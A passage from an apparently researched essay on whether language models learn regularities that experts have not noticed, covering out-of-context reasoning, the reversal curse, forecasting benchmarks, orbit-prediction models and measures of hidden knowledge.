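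After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It had already done so 49% of the time before seeing any replies, so the replies had less effect than the 84% figure suggests. It did not identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds to use more words beginning with vowels. A model that had read the description of Axolotl reached 50% after four rounds, while one that had not read it needed all seven. The description may have helped the model to recognise what the training was for, but with only three chatbots this is weak evidence.

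### One added direction

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that a very simple change to a model can be enough for it to infer a city from thousands of distances. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, along with a task in which the model learns to choose either risky or safe options. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, which they placed in a single layer.

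The researchers then looked at what the add-on contributed to the model's activations. They compared its contribution at 40 points, half of them in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions nearly all lay along the same line. In effect, the add-on had learned to add roughly the same list of numbers, v, to the activations h, whatever the text was about:

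h′ = h + v

Researchers call v a steering vector. When Wang and colleagues trained v directly, without the add-on, the model answered the out-of-context questions at least as well as before. For the city and function tasks, they added v only where the code name appeared. For the model trained to be safe, the words most closely aligned with v included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

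Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had an internal representation of the concept, which many other parts of the network used. Training produced a vector that pushed the activations towards that representation, and those other parts then responded to it as usual. If a model's activations for "City 50337" resemble those for Paris, it can answer questions about food and language without working out anything more.

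This might also explain why narrow training can have broad effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier experiments of this kind. In one, a model trained to write insecure code would say its code was insecure. In another, a model trained to use 19th-century bird names began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century.

The explanation has gaps. If v simply turned a code name into London, it should resemble the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the code name. Wang and colleagues found almost no resemblance, and retraining from a different random start gave a quite different vector. The vectors for cities and functions had no readable meaning. When the researchers put add-ons in every layer, as is common in practice, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on those two tasks.

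If the explanation is broadly right, it limits what these experiments show about unnoticed regularities. The model can link a new name to Paris because it already has a rich concept of Paris, but it may have no existing concept for a regularity that no one has stated.

### Why training joins facts, including some that do not belong together

Other researchers have asked why training would generalise at all, when a model could memorise each fact. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained five open models on two kinds of fact about invented people. For a fifth of the people, the training text included both facts, such as that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French. For the rest, it included only the first, such as that Raul lives in Paris. The researchers then tested whether the models would infer that Raul speaks French.

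The models usually inferred the correct language. The researchers ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 for the top answer, and the correct language had an average rank between 0 and 0.13. But the models also learned pairings that made no sense. If the people in Paris in the training text wrote code in Java, the models tended to conclude that Raul, who was also in Paris, did too. On four sets of invented pairings, the average ranks ran from 0.15 to 4.55. Guessing among the five possible answers of the right kind would give an average rank of 2, and three of the 20 scores were worse than that. The models learned false links less reliably than true ones but still learned most of them, from as few as four examples of each.

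To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer. It stores a table of scores linking people to answers. A small version, made up for illustration, would look like this:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

Training fixes three of the scores but does not determine x. The value the network learns for x depends on how it stores the table. If it stores the scores directly, gradient descent (the usual training method, which makes many small adjustments) favours the table with the smallest sum of squared scores. That table has x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language.

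Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, instead store such a table as the product of two smaller sets of parameters. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent then favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. These values measure how strongly the table varies along each of its independent directions. In the example, the nuclear norm is 2.24 when x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x = 1. The two columns are then identical, so a single pattern describes the whole table, and mathematicians call such a table low-rank. This resembles the compression argument for shared structure, but here the preference comes from the training procedure and does not require a shortage of space.

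The researchers also proved how strongly the network draws the inference. On a scale where every answer seen in training leads its rivals by at least 1, the unseen answer leads by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

Here m_train is the number of people in a city for whom the text gives both facts, and m_test is the number for whom it gives only the first. When m_train is 1 and m_test is 3, the lead is at least 0.58. The lead is positive whenever m_train is at least 1.

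This calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean. Replacing "French" with "Java" gives the same x, so the tendency that lets a model extend a real rule also makes it extend a coincidence. The proof covers only a very simplified network, but if large models behave similarly, the appearance of an unnoticed regularity in a model's output is weak evidence that the regularity is real.

### Facts learned in one direction

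Given these results, models do surprisingly badly at a much easier inference. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer with A when asked about B. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

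Next-token prediction helps explain why a model can learn a fact in one direction but not the other. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that when a sentence names a director before a film, a model reading from left to right learns to predict the film from the director, but that sentence never requires it to predict the director from the film.

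According to Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. Rare facts are the least likely to appear in both orders.

In the functions task, however, models that had seen only inputs followed by outputs could also work out an input from an output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this was possible because the functions followed simple rules that the models already knew how to invert. For example, a model that has learned that a function adds 14 can subtract 14. No rule connects Daphne Barrington's name to her film, so a model can't work out one from the other in this way.

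### Having all the pieces

The reversal curse may be one case of a more general problem. In experiments from the 1920s onwards, psychologists let rats explore a maze containing food and water when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored both, but when they returned hungry they ran straight to the food. They had learned where the food was before this was useful to them, which psychologists call latent learning. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that neural networks mostly fail to learn in this way.

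In one test, the Google DeepMind team trained a small language model from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. Some documents listed a codebook's definitions, and others used it to encode a message. For certain codebooks, some symbols appeared in the definitions but never in an encoded message. The trained model could recite those definitions and could encode the symbols correctly when the definitions were in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero when they were not.

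Another test used 1,000 invented entities. The model saw 20,000 statements, and for 19,800 of them it also saw the reverse. It still could not reverse the remaining 200, so a lack of examples of reversal does not explain the failure.

The model became much better at reversing the statements and encoding the symbols when the researchers put the relevant training document back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. But the researchers chose the relevant document themselves, and someone looking for an unnoticed connection usually does not know which documents to retrieve. Swanson had this problem with fish oil.

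Models did better when the data contained associations that pointed to the answer. If a model has read that eagles are birds and that many other birds have wings, it can predict that eagles have wings with little logical reasoning. On a dataset rich in such associations, the model handled reversals fairly well, and its accuracy fell when the researchers made the associations less useful. Real text is full of these associations, so the tests may understate what a model can infer from ordinary documents. The associations may also explain some apparent successes, such as models that learn about a German-speaking chatbot and then answer in German.

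### Repairs that add a second fact

Changing the training task can largely remove the reversal curse. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that GLM, trained with a different objective, answered about 80% of questions correctly on a reversal test where the standard model Llama scored 0%. Golovneva and colleagues also got much better results by training on each text twice, once with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

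Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that these repairs give the model a single idea of the fact that it can use in either direction. They trained models to fill in hidden words using the text before and after them. On the invented celebrities, accuracy on the reversed question rose from near zero to 86% for one type of model and 45% for another. When the researchers never hid the name at the start of the sentence, accuracy fell to 0%. The models could answer the reversed question only if training had made them predict that name.

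The researchers then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse and found them far apart. In one type of model, the reverse was about as distant as an unrelated fact. If the model used one standard operation for reversing, a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) should have been able to distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to certain other facts, but it could not. The probe could detect only simple, linear relationships, so a more complicated link remains possible. But the simplest interpretation is that the repaired models had stored two separate facts. Training like this teaches a model the inferences that the training task requires, and people cannot design a task to require a connection they have not thought of.

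### When a model has the conclusion and when only the pieces

These results fit together if a model learns a conclusion mainly when the conclusion helps it predict the training text. Once a model has identified City 50337 as Paris, it can predict thousands of distances without storing each one. But knowing who directed "A Journey Through Time" doesn't help it predict a sentence that begins with the director's name. This explanation remains an interpretation, because none of the experiments varied only how much the conclusion helps with prediction.

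On this view, a side effect scattered over many case reports is a promising candidate, because knowing that the drug causes it helps a model predict every report. The link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease is a poor candidate, because it would not have helped a model predict anything written before Swanson. The model would probably have had to combine the two premises when someone asked. Imran and colleagues review research that found models weak at combining facts in this way without writing out the steps, though Evans recommends starting with more recent results by Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls a notable update.

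The conclusion also has to be something the model can represent. The experiments worked best when z was a famous city or a simple function, and worst when the model had to describe a mixture of unnamed functions. That mixture was the closest any of the experiments came to a pattern that people have no concept for.

All of the successes described here come from fine-tuning or from small models. Pretraining, the original training on a vast corpus, is much less favourable. In the city experiment, every document was a hint, and there were 5,045 for each city. In pretraining, the hints of a rare pattern may be billions of tokens apart. Real hints also vary in wording; a drug, for example, may appear under several brand names. Treutlein and colleagues expected pretraining to be harder for such reasons but noted that more varied text might also help.

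Evans summarises a 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, who trained networks from scratch on symbolic data. The networks first memorised facts, then learned to combine them in familiar ways, and only later in unfamiliar ones. If language models develop similarly, their training may also end after they have memorised the cases of a rare pattern but before they generalise from them.

The reversal curse, by contrast, does appear in models trained on trillions of tokens. Researchers could test whether the successes also appear in such models by planting hints about an invented fact in a pretraining corpus, at several known frequencies and without a shared label, and then asking the trained models about the fact.

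## Tests of whether models know regularities that experts do not

In the experiments on hidden cities and coins, the researchers wrote the evidence themselves and knew the answer. Other researchers ask models to predict results that nobody had published when the training text ended, and compare the predictions with the actual results. These studies come closest to directly testing whether a model has learned something that experts do not know.

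### New thermoelectric materials

A thermoelectric material converts heat into electricity. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) looked for good thermoelectrics that nobody had studied as thermoelectrics. They collected 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 and kept the 1.5 million on inorganic materials. They then trained Word2vec, a small neural network, to predict which words appear near a given word in these abstracts. This training produces a word embedding for each word, here a vector of 200 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers supplied no chemical information beyond the abstracts, and chemical formulas were treated like any other word.

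They then ranked materials by how well each one's vector m lined up with the vector t for "thermoelectric":

score = (m · t) / (|m| |t|)

A high score means the network predicts that the two words will appear together. Some high-scoring materials had never shared an abstract with "thermoelectric" or a related keyword, and the researchers treated these as predictions. For example, CsAgGa₂Se₄ scored highly through its links to words such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which are also linked to known thermoelectrics. Swanson similarly connected fish oil to Raynaud's disease through shared terms, but Word2vec adds up many weak links at once. The method probably works because the network is small. A model that fitted the corpus perfectly would have learned that these materials never appear with "thermoelectric".

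The first check used existing quantum-mechanical calculations of the power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance. The ten highest-ranked candidates averaged 40.8 microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared, compared with 11.5 for all 7,663 candidates and 17.0 for 1,820 known thermoelectrics.

The researchers also tested the method on past literature by retraining the network on 18 versions of the corpus, each ending in a different year, and following the top 50 predictions from each. Within five years, these materials were on average eight times as likely as random unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics. The ratio fell to three when the comparison was limited to materials with a band gap, which most thermoelectrics need. Much of the advantage over random choice therefore came from favoring materials with a band gap, which any materials scientist would know to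 do.

One of the top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 was CuGaTe₂. Researchers first reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it turned out to be one of the best. Researchers reported two others as promising thermoelectrics eight or nine years after the method would first have listed them. The last two, which contain toxic or expensive elements, were still unstudied in 2019. Anubhav Jain, who led the project, said in a Berkeley Lab statement that he had expected the algorithm to describe past work, not find new connections.

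This is good evidence that even a very simple network can find signs of useful materials in published text years before anyone reports them. It is weaker evidence that the network knew something experts didn't, because no materials scientists made predictions for comparison. The historical test also counted a prediction as successful if someone studied the material, whether or not it performed well, so the network may partly have predicted what researchers would find interesting. One candidate, ReS₂, rose sharply in the ranking in 2015, when researchers reported a record for another layered material.

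An idea absent from the corpus was not necessarily new. When Tshitoyan and colleagues searched by hand for the first 150 predictions from the full corpus, they found that 48 were already in thermoelectric papers outside the corpus.

### Correlations between personality items

Experts took part in a test reported in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025). The task was to estimate the correlation between people's answers to two questionnaire statements, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". Correlations run from −1 (people who agree with one statement tend to reject the other) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (people who agree with one tend to agree with the other).

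*Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024), a preprint, compared people's and models' estimates of the correlations in 249 pairs from a large published inventory. The researchers asked 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and behavioural science (44% of the academics were graduate students) to estimate about 30 pairs each. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two leading language models of 2024, estimated all 249, as did PersonalityMap, a specialised network trained on nearly a million measured correlations instead of text. Two of the researchers had created PersonalityMap, which they declared in the preprint.

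| Predictor | Average error of individual predictors | Correlation of pooled estimates with the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Experts | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

The pooled estimate is the median of a group's answers or, for each language model, the median of three runs. PersonalityMap gives the same answer every time, so one run was enough.

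GPT-4o had a lower average error than 70% of individual experts, and Claude had a lower average error than 95% of them. But the experts' median estimates tracked the true values better than either model did, and so did the laypeople's. The experts' median estimates also had a lower average error than GPT-4o's, and did not differ significantly from Claude's on this measure. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models were good at judging how large such correlations usually are, while people were better at judging which pairs were more strongly related.

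Pooling helps because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If people err independently, apart from a mistake b that they all share, the expected squared error of the average of n guesses is

b² + σ²/n

where σ measures how much individuals differ. With b at 0.1 and σ at 0.25, a typical individual is off by about 0.27 and a group of 20 by about 0.11. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people may give something like their pooled opinion. It could then beat nearly every expert without knowing anything that the experts do not know as a group. The fair comparison is therefore with pooled experts, and on that comparison these two models, now several generations old, showed no special knowledge.

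The inventory's results were also public, so the models might have read about them. Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy avoided this problem in a study published in *iScience* in August 2026. They had GPT-4 write two new questionnaires, one based on the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, and the other on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 predicted the answers before 600 people filled in both questionnaires. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, its predictions of the average answer to each item correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the DSM-5 questionnaire and 0.85 for the astrology one. For its predictions of how items related to each other, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.69, respectively. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that the questionnaires had not existed online and that repeated runs gave very similar predictions.

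The astrology questionnaire gives some evidence that GPT-4 was not just repeating its source. According to Therapy Toronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses*, the textbook groups traits by zodiac element, but participants' answers did not follow those groups. GPT-4's predictions still matched the answers fairly well.

This design ensures that GPT-4 had not read the results, but its answers could still reflect pooled common opinion, because psychologists have studied similar statements for decades and most people have some idea of which traits go together. The laypeople's median reached 0.88 on the 2025 test, although a high score was easier to reach because two-thirds of those pairs had clearly positive or negative correlations.

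### Results of neuroscience experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test based on 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the real abstract.

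The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than asking the model which version was real. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss over a version's tokens.

Fifteen models averaged 81.4% correct, while 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. The human score rose to 66.2% when counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, and versions trained for conversation did worse than the originals.

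The models' accuracy fell sharply when they were given only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so they were using more than the wording of the results. Different items were also difficult for the models than for the experts. Difficulty rankings correlated at only 0.15 between models and experts, compared with 0.75 between models.

That difference suggests that models and experts relied on partly different information. Luo and colleagues tested this in a 2025 follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, by combining human and model judgments and giving more weight to whichever was more confident. They report that the combinations beat either people or models alone, so each contributed something the other lacked.

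The 18-percentage-point gap is between models and individual experts. If the experts' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five experts would be right 74% of the time and a vote of 15 would be right 86% of the time, which is above the models' average. Real experts share some mistakes, so voting would help less. The comparison does not show whether the models knew anything that neuroscientists as a group did not.

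It is also unclear how much of the models' success depended on knowledge of the brain. The opening of an abstract usually leads up to its result, and journals tend to publish results that make a coherent story, so a model could do well by picking the version that better fits the story. Giving the models only the altered sentences does not rule this out, because it removes the story along with the methods. The rewriting may also have left small traces in the wording. But experts had the same clues, so they explain the gap between models and experts only if models are better at using them.

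### Results of social-science experiments

In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to predict the sizes of effects in survey experiments. They collected 70 experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. All the experiments were preregistered: the experimenters had filed their plans before they saw the data. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and the researchers calculated the predicted effect from the difference between the simulated responses.

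In an earlier version with slightly different data, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the actual effects. GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, so GPT-4 cannot have been relying only on results it had read.

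The newest test covers economics and uses much stronger models. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked them to predict the effects. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026, and the models had no web access. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Vivalt used only the 862 questions from papers released since May.

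Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies between people. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Part of each error is random noise in the trials. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, the model's mean squared error was 0.0145, which is 55% lower than the average's 0.0323. The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and it did so about that often.

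This is strong evidence that models can predict the results of new experiments. But Vivalt compared the forecasts with simple averages, not with economists' forecasts, so the study does not test whether economists already expected these results. Results that a model can forecast from published work may not surprise anyone. Vivalt suggests that economists should try more ambitious projects, given how well models can forecast the current ones.

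*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a study of economic field experiments in which language models had blind spots on topics such as gender, ethnicity and social norms. Some useful regularities may be easier to learn from data than from text. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on individual responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies it had not seen were 26% closer to people's actual responses than before this training.

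### Leaked answers and selected successes

A model can appear to predict a result that was in its training text. To check for this, Luo and colleagues looked for passages that a model predicted very easily but that a standard compression program could not shorten much, which is a sign of memorisation. They found this sign in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts. But where the training text was known, articles inside and outside it got very similar scores. They take this to mean that models store articles as general patterns. It also means that the check could miss an article that a model had read once.

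Their other checks are more convincing. Models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, though the early papers were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. The team also trained a small model only on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it too beat the experts.

Vivalt excluded any study whose findings had become public before the test period and asked the models to flag results they recalled. The models flagged none in the final set of papers, but they flagged some from papers Vivalt had already excluded. A few badly predicted papers also account for most of the average error, so one leaked result would hardly have reduced it.

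A study's plan can contain hints too, such as results from a pilot. Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer plans. The extra detail may have helped the models reason about the treatment, or it may have revealed what the researchers expected.

Selecting successes can make any method look good, because a model that offers thousands of candidates will sometimes be right. The average over all 18 historical tests is therefore better evidence than a single striking case such as CuGaTe₂. How often the predictions succeed also depends on the baseline rate. If researchers take up 1% of random materials, "eight times as likely" means they take up 8% of the predicted ones.

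Selection can also happen before anyone scores the predictions. AI models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans in Vivalt's study, and about a tenth of them reached the main sample. Most of the others had no matching result in the published paper. The checks on how well questions matched results did not use the models' forecasts, which prevents one kind of bias. But the economists chose which results to report in their papers, and they may have left out unexpected or hard-to-interpret ones.

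### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Even an honest and accurate prediction does not show which regularity a model has learned. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law also applies to problems other than orbits.

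Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would learn Newton's laws. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, about 20 billion tokens. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position for solar systems that were not in the training data.

The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas that fitted the model made no physical sense, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different one. For one sample the best fit was

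F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

To test for learned structure more generally, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on many small made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the true state of a system. A model that had learned to track that state should treat two inputs with the same state alike, such as two sequences of moves in the board game Othello that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games nearly always made legal moves. But on the made-up tasks it scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as a network with no training on the game (0.71). Models trained to reconstruct the board often got it wrong but still got the set of legal moves right, so they had learned roughly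 as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the model's failure on orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. The model had not fully learned which tokens were close together in space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up.

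The new model learned different regularities depending on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. The model with the longer history made better long-range predictions, so someone choosing between the two on accuracy alone would have picked the one that had learned Kepler's regularity over the one that had learned Newton's.

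The original model had learned regularities of some kind, since its predictions worked on new solar systems. But these results show that success at one task is weak evidence that a model has learned a general law that would help with others. A model that predicts the results of drug trials well might have learned how a class of drugs works, or it might have learned many separate rules of thumb that fail on a new drug.

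Both teams also relied on knowing which law they were looking for, and researchers searching for an unnoticed regularity would not have that knowledge. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the true state before they could test for it, and Liu and colleagues had to choose which quantities to look for in the activations.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would begin with a pattern that is absent from the training text. Researchers would need a searchable training corpus with a fixed end date. They would also have to search outside it, since 48 of the 150 predicted thermoelectrics turned up elsewhere. A keyword search would not be enough, because someone may have described the pattern in different words.

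The model, or a method applied to it, would then have to produce the pattern as a general statement before anyone had the data to test it. Suppose the pattern was that drugs blocking a certain receptor can cause patients to lose their sense of smell. The researchers would publish this statement with a list of which drugs should have the effect and which should not. They would also publish every other pattern the model had produced, so that nobody could later report only the successes.

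A group of pharmacologists would predict each drug's effect from the same information, and the researchers would pool their answers. Only the drugs on which the model and the pooled experts disagreed could show whether the model knew more, however accurate its predictions were overall.

The final step is to collect new data. People can check a mathematical result by reading its proof, but they have to test a claim about side effects on patient records created after the researchers published the prediction. The test should also cover several drugs, because one correct prediction could be luck and would not establish a pattern.

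The number of proposed patterns also matters. Suppose the model proposes 20, and 10% of comparable proposals from other sources are true. About two of the 20 should then be true even if the model has no special knowledge. If the outcomes are independent, seven or more would be true by chance in only about one in 400 such tests.

Researchers could also retrain the model without the relevant case reports and see whether the prediction disappeared, to show that the knowledge came from the scattered evidence. Retraining takes little compute for a network like Word2vec, which Tshitoyan and colleagues trained on 18 versions of their corpus. It would take a great deal for a large language model, but a smaller model might be enough to test the method.

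## Why a model's answers can leave out what it has learned

People can't test a pattern until they get the model to produce it, and asking may not be enough. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people don't write that a drug has a side effect nobody has noticed. The model's most probable answer about the drug therefore leaves out that side effect, even if it has learned to associate the two from case reports.

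### The imitation problem

Suppose that a question about some ailment appears many times in the training text. In 90% of cases the answer names a popular remedy that doesn't work, and in 10% it names one that does. If the model gives the working remedy a probability of q and the popular one the rest, its average loss on the answer is

L(q) = −0.9 ln(1 − q) − 0.1 ln(q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when q = 0.1 and the model's probabilities match what people wrote. A model that had learned which remedy works, and gave it a probability of 0.9, would have a loss of 2.08, so training would push it back towards the popular mistake. More text of the same kind would not help, because a better predictor reproduces the mistake more exactly.

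In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described this problem using GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time. GPT-3 had trained on so much text about illnesses and remedies that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, and its responses to certain prompts suggested that it could. But given a question about symptoms, it would often continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understood less about illness than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had got it.

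Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that GPT-3 had a lot of medical knowledge, but that nobody knew where in the network it was or how to make the model apply it. He was more hopeful about finding the knowledge inside the network than about shaping the outputs with more training. Others thought the problem was mostly in how OpenAI offered the model, and that it would use what it had learned if developers trained it on pairs of questions and good answers. Judging by later assistants, they seem to have been largely right about ordinary medical questions, because doctors can supply good answers to those, though not to questions about side effects that no doctor has noticed.

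Even when a model expresses doubt, it may only be imitating its training text. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no post-training. Its average perplexity was 31 on 92 descriptions of real historical events and 75 on 92 descriptions of invented ones, so its probabilities distinguished fact from fiction. But its answers did not reflect this distinction, since phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. The model had learned these phrases from old texts in which ministers politely call themselves ignorant before giving a confident answer.

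The difference in stated doubt comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, so Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. Familiar phrases may also explain part of the perplexity gap. Part of one real event, a general's march from Longxi, appears 40 times in the training text, while an invented campaign against the Arab Empire never appears. Six of eight models across three languages showed the gap, and none reliably expressed doubt about what it had not learned.

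### What training removes and what it keeps

One might object that training should remove any knowledge that human writers lack. A model could pick up such knowledge by accident, then learn from more text exactly what people don't know and stop using that knowledge.

Training rewards a model for using a pattern in some kinds of text and omitting it in others. Suppose a drug makes some patients lose their sense of smell. In case reports, mentions of this symptom follow the drug's name more often than chance would predict, but the symptom never appears in the drug's official list of side effects. The model with the lowest loss would predict the symptom in the reports and leave it out of the list. A question to an assistant resembles the official list more than it resembles a case report, so the model may leave the symptom out of its answer too.

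Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. His example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Someone can write "8,633, 89, 97" by choosing two primes and multiplying them. To predict what follows 8,633, a model has to factor it, which for large numbers is far harder than multiplying. Similarly, experimenters record results that nature determined, so a model may predict the results in their reports better by learning something about nature that the experimenters did not understand.

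That argument shows that training would reward such learning, but not that the learning happens. Large products remain hard to factorise however strongly training rewards it, and the transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly had not learned the law of gravitation. The objection also applies fully to regularities that would not help a model predict its training text, such as the link between fish oil and Raynaud's.

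### What post-training can reward

Post-training shifts a model from predicting what a person would write next to giving answers that raters would approve. Suppose that in 1985 a developer had asked doctors to rate a model's answers about Raynaud's disease. If 80% approved of a standard drug and 10% approved of fish oil, the model would get more reward for recommending the drug. Post-training could make the model even less likely to mention fish oil than it was before.

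Training on people's ratings can still make a model's answers better than what people write, because people often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. In 2020, OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts by rewarding the summaries that people preferred, and the models' summaries were better than the ones the posters had written. But raters can only reward what they can judge, and they cannot judge a claim about a regularity that people have not noticed unless the model can also give evidence that lets them check it.

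For mathematics and programming, developers can replace raters with automatic checks, which can reward a correct answer that nobody knew beforehand. Checking factual answers, however, requires an answer key. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding checkable answers can teach a model to recall more of the facts it has stored, but people already knew those facts.

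Post-training seems to leave much of a model's stored knowledge in place. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared several models before and after post-training. The models stored facts in the same locations afterward, though post-training adapted how they represented those facts and added new representations. The pattern in their activations that distinguishes true statements from false ones also stayed almost the same, while the pattern associated with refusing a request changed much more. This suggests that post-training mainly changes what a model does with its knowledge. If so, a regularity that people haven't noticed might survive post-training. However, Du tested facts that people know, and a rarer pattern might be more fragile.

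### Measuring hidden knowledge

To find out how much more a model encodes than its outputs show, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, needed a measure that works for both. They take a question and a list of candidate answers, give each candidate a score, and count how often a correct answer beats an incorrect one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

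K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

The researchers tried three external scores. The first was the probability that the model would produce the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a candidate answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability it gave to "True". Their internal score came from a probe that used the model's activations to estimate whether an answer was correct.

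One of their questions, put to Google's model Gemma 2 9B, was which company produced the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The scores for six candidates, leaving out the one adjusted for length, were:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
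| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

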